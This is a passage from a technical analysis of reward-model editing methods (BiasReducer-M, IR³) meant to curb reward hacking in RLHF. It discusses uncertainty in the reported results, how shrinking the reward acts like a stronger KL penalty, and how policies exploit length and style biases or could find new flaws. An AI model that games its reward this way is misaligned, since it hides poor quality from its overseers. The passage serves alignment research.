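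The description of the training gives no error bars or number of repeated runs, but we can estimate some of the uncertainty. With 100 responses per policy, the difference in verbosity is 16 points for Qwen3-4B (95% interval roughly 3 to 29) and 15 points for Llama-3.2-3B (about 2 to 28). These intervals treat the two sets of responses as independent and ignore differences between training runs, which can be large in reinforcement learning. If individual quality scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, the quality difference of 0.24 for Qwen3-4B is smaller than its standard error.

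The choice of RM-Mistral-7B as the reward model also favours the edit. BiasReducer-M raised this model's accuracy on Arena-StyleConflict by 35.8 points, compared with an average of 13.5 for the other four reward models. RM-Mistral-7B also had the largest gain on JudgeBiasBench and the second largest on RM-Bench-Hard. With a reward model that has a weaker style bias, the edit would have less exploitation to prevent. The policies are small, and their average quality scores of about 4 to 4.5 fall between "substantially flawed" and "partially helpful" on the judge's scale. Stronger policies might find different ways to exploit the reward.

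All the quality scores come from one AI judge. Liu and colleagues instructed it not to reward length, formatting or a confident tone, but they report no comparison with human ratings for this test. They also asked it to look for unsupported confidence, but the published tables don't include the results. And 80 rounds may be too few to reveal later problems, since a policy's true quality can rise at first and then fall with further optimisation.

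### Why smaller rewards can look like less hacking

An edit can also reduce hacking without removing a bias, by shrinking the differences in reward between responses. With a KL penalty of strength β, the optimal policy depends on the reward r only through r/β. Halving every difference in reward therefore has the same effect as doubling the penalty, which keeps the policy closer to its starting point.

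An edit can reduce hacking just by shrinking the whole reward, which makes the policy learn less of everything. For example, the two-entry head w = (2, 1) weights quality by 2 and length by 1. If one response is one unit longer than another but no better, training to the optimum with β = 0.5 multiplies its odds by exp(1/0.5), or about 7.4. An edit that only halves the head to (1, 0.5) lowers this factor to 2.7, so the trained policy writes fewer long answers, although the reward still favours length just as much relative to quality. The factor for a response that is one unit better also falls, from 55 to 7.4.

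Real edits tend to shrink the reward. Removing a direction v from the head at strength α changes its squared length to

‖w′‖² = ‖w‖² − α(2 − α)(v · w)²

BiasReducer's strengths never exceed 2, and any strength between 0 and 2 shortens the head unless the head gave v no weight. A shorter head usually spreads scores over a smaller range, although this also depends on how the activations vary. For example, editing with the hedging probe cut one Skywork model's average margin to about a quarter. If all score differences shrank by that factor, the edit would have the same effect as making the KL penalty almost four times stronger.

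Best-of-N avoids this problem, because multiplying every score by the same positive number never changes which one is highest. Standard GRPO avoids it too, because dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels any uniform change of scale.

Unlike uniform rescaling, removing a bias can give the remaining features more weight when rewards are divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose that quality and length vary independently within a group and contribute standard deviations of 1 and 2 to the reward. The total standard deviation is then √5, or about 2.24, so a response of average length whose quality adds one point to the reward gets an advantage of 0.45. If an edit removes the length part, the standard deviation falls to 1 and the same response gets an advantage of 1. The overall pressure on the policy is as strong as before, but all of it now favours quality. If the responses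 hardly differ in quality, the division amplifies whatever else remains in the reward, including other biases.

Liu and colleagues cite the standard version of GRPO but don't describe how they computed the advantage, and some variants don't divide by the standard deviation of the rewards. If theirs didn't, part of the improvement could come from smaller rewards. That would not easily explain the results for Llama-3.2-3B. Weakening the original reward should have left the policy between its starting point and the end of the original run, at 301 to 318 words per response and with 66% to 70% of responses judged verbose. The edited run ended at 291 words and 55%. For Qwen3-4B, length and verbosity after the edited run do lie between those of the starting policy and the original run, so smaller rewards could explain them, although the quality score rose more than it did with the original reward.

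The best-of-N results, which used the same reward model and policies, show that the edit changed the ranking of responses and not just the scale of the scores. Researchers could test the effect of scale directly by training another policy on the original reward, scaled down to match the spread of the edited one. They could also compare policies at the same KL divergence from their starting point.

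### Adjusting the edit during training

A fixed edit may stop working as the policy's responses change. *IR³* (2026) proposes a way to adjust the edit's strength during training. The method starts with a policy that has already learned to exploit its reward, and trains a new reward model to distinguish that policy's responses from those the policy produced before RLHF. This reconstructs the reward that changed the policy's behaviour.

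A sparse autoencoder then splits the final hidden state into features. Its training includes a penalty on any error that would change the reward, which addresses the reconstruction problem in earlier feature edits. Using known examples of hacked responses, the method flags features that raise the reward and contribute at least two standard deviations more than usual. The reward then has two parts, R_clean and R_hack, with the flagged features in the second. The simplest repair trains the policy on R_clean alone, which is an edit of strength 1. Another uses

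R_clean − η × R_hack

Because the multiplier on the flagged features changes from 1 to −η, this is an edit of strength 1 + η. In a third version, the developer sets a ceiling ε on the average of R_hack, and training repeatedly updates the multiplier λ that replaces η:

λ ← max(0, λ + step size × (average R_hack − ε))

The edit strengthens while the policy's responses exceed the ceiling and weakens once they fall below it. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) proposes a related penalty outside the reward model, which lowers a response's GRPO advantage if the response scores above average along a direction associated with shortcuts.

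*IR³* tested its reconstructed rewards using Llama-2-7B and five known reward models. The reconstructed rewards agreed with the originals on 83.8% to 87.8% of response pairs. Policies trained on the reconstructed rewards were nearly as good as those trained on the originals, winning 45.8% to 49.2% of comparisons against them. These tests check the reconstruction before any features are removed, so they don't measure how well the edits work.

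We can infer only the ratio r/β from a policy's behaviour, because doubling both the reward r and the penalty strength β leaves that behaviour unchanged. Removing features can shrink the reward relative to a fixed β, which again makes the policy change less. The KL penalty in this method also works against the repair by pulling the policy toward the earlier version that already exploits the reward. And λ responds only to features flagged before training, so it would not rise if the policy found a different flaw.
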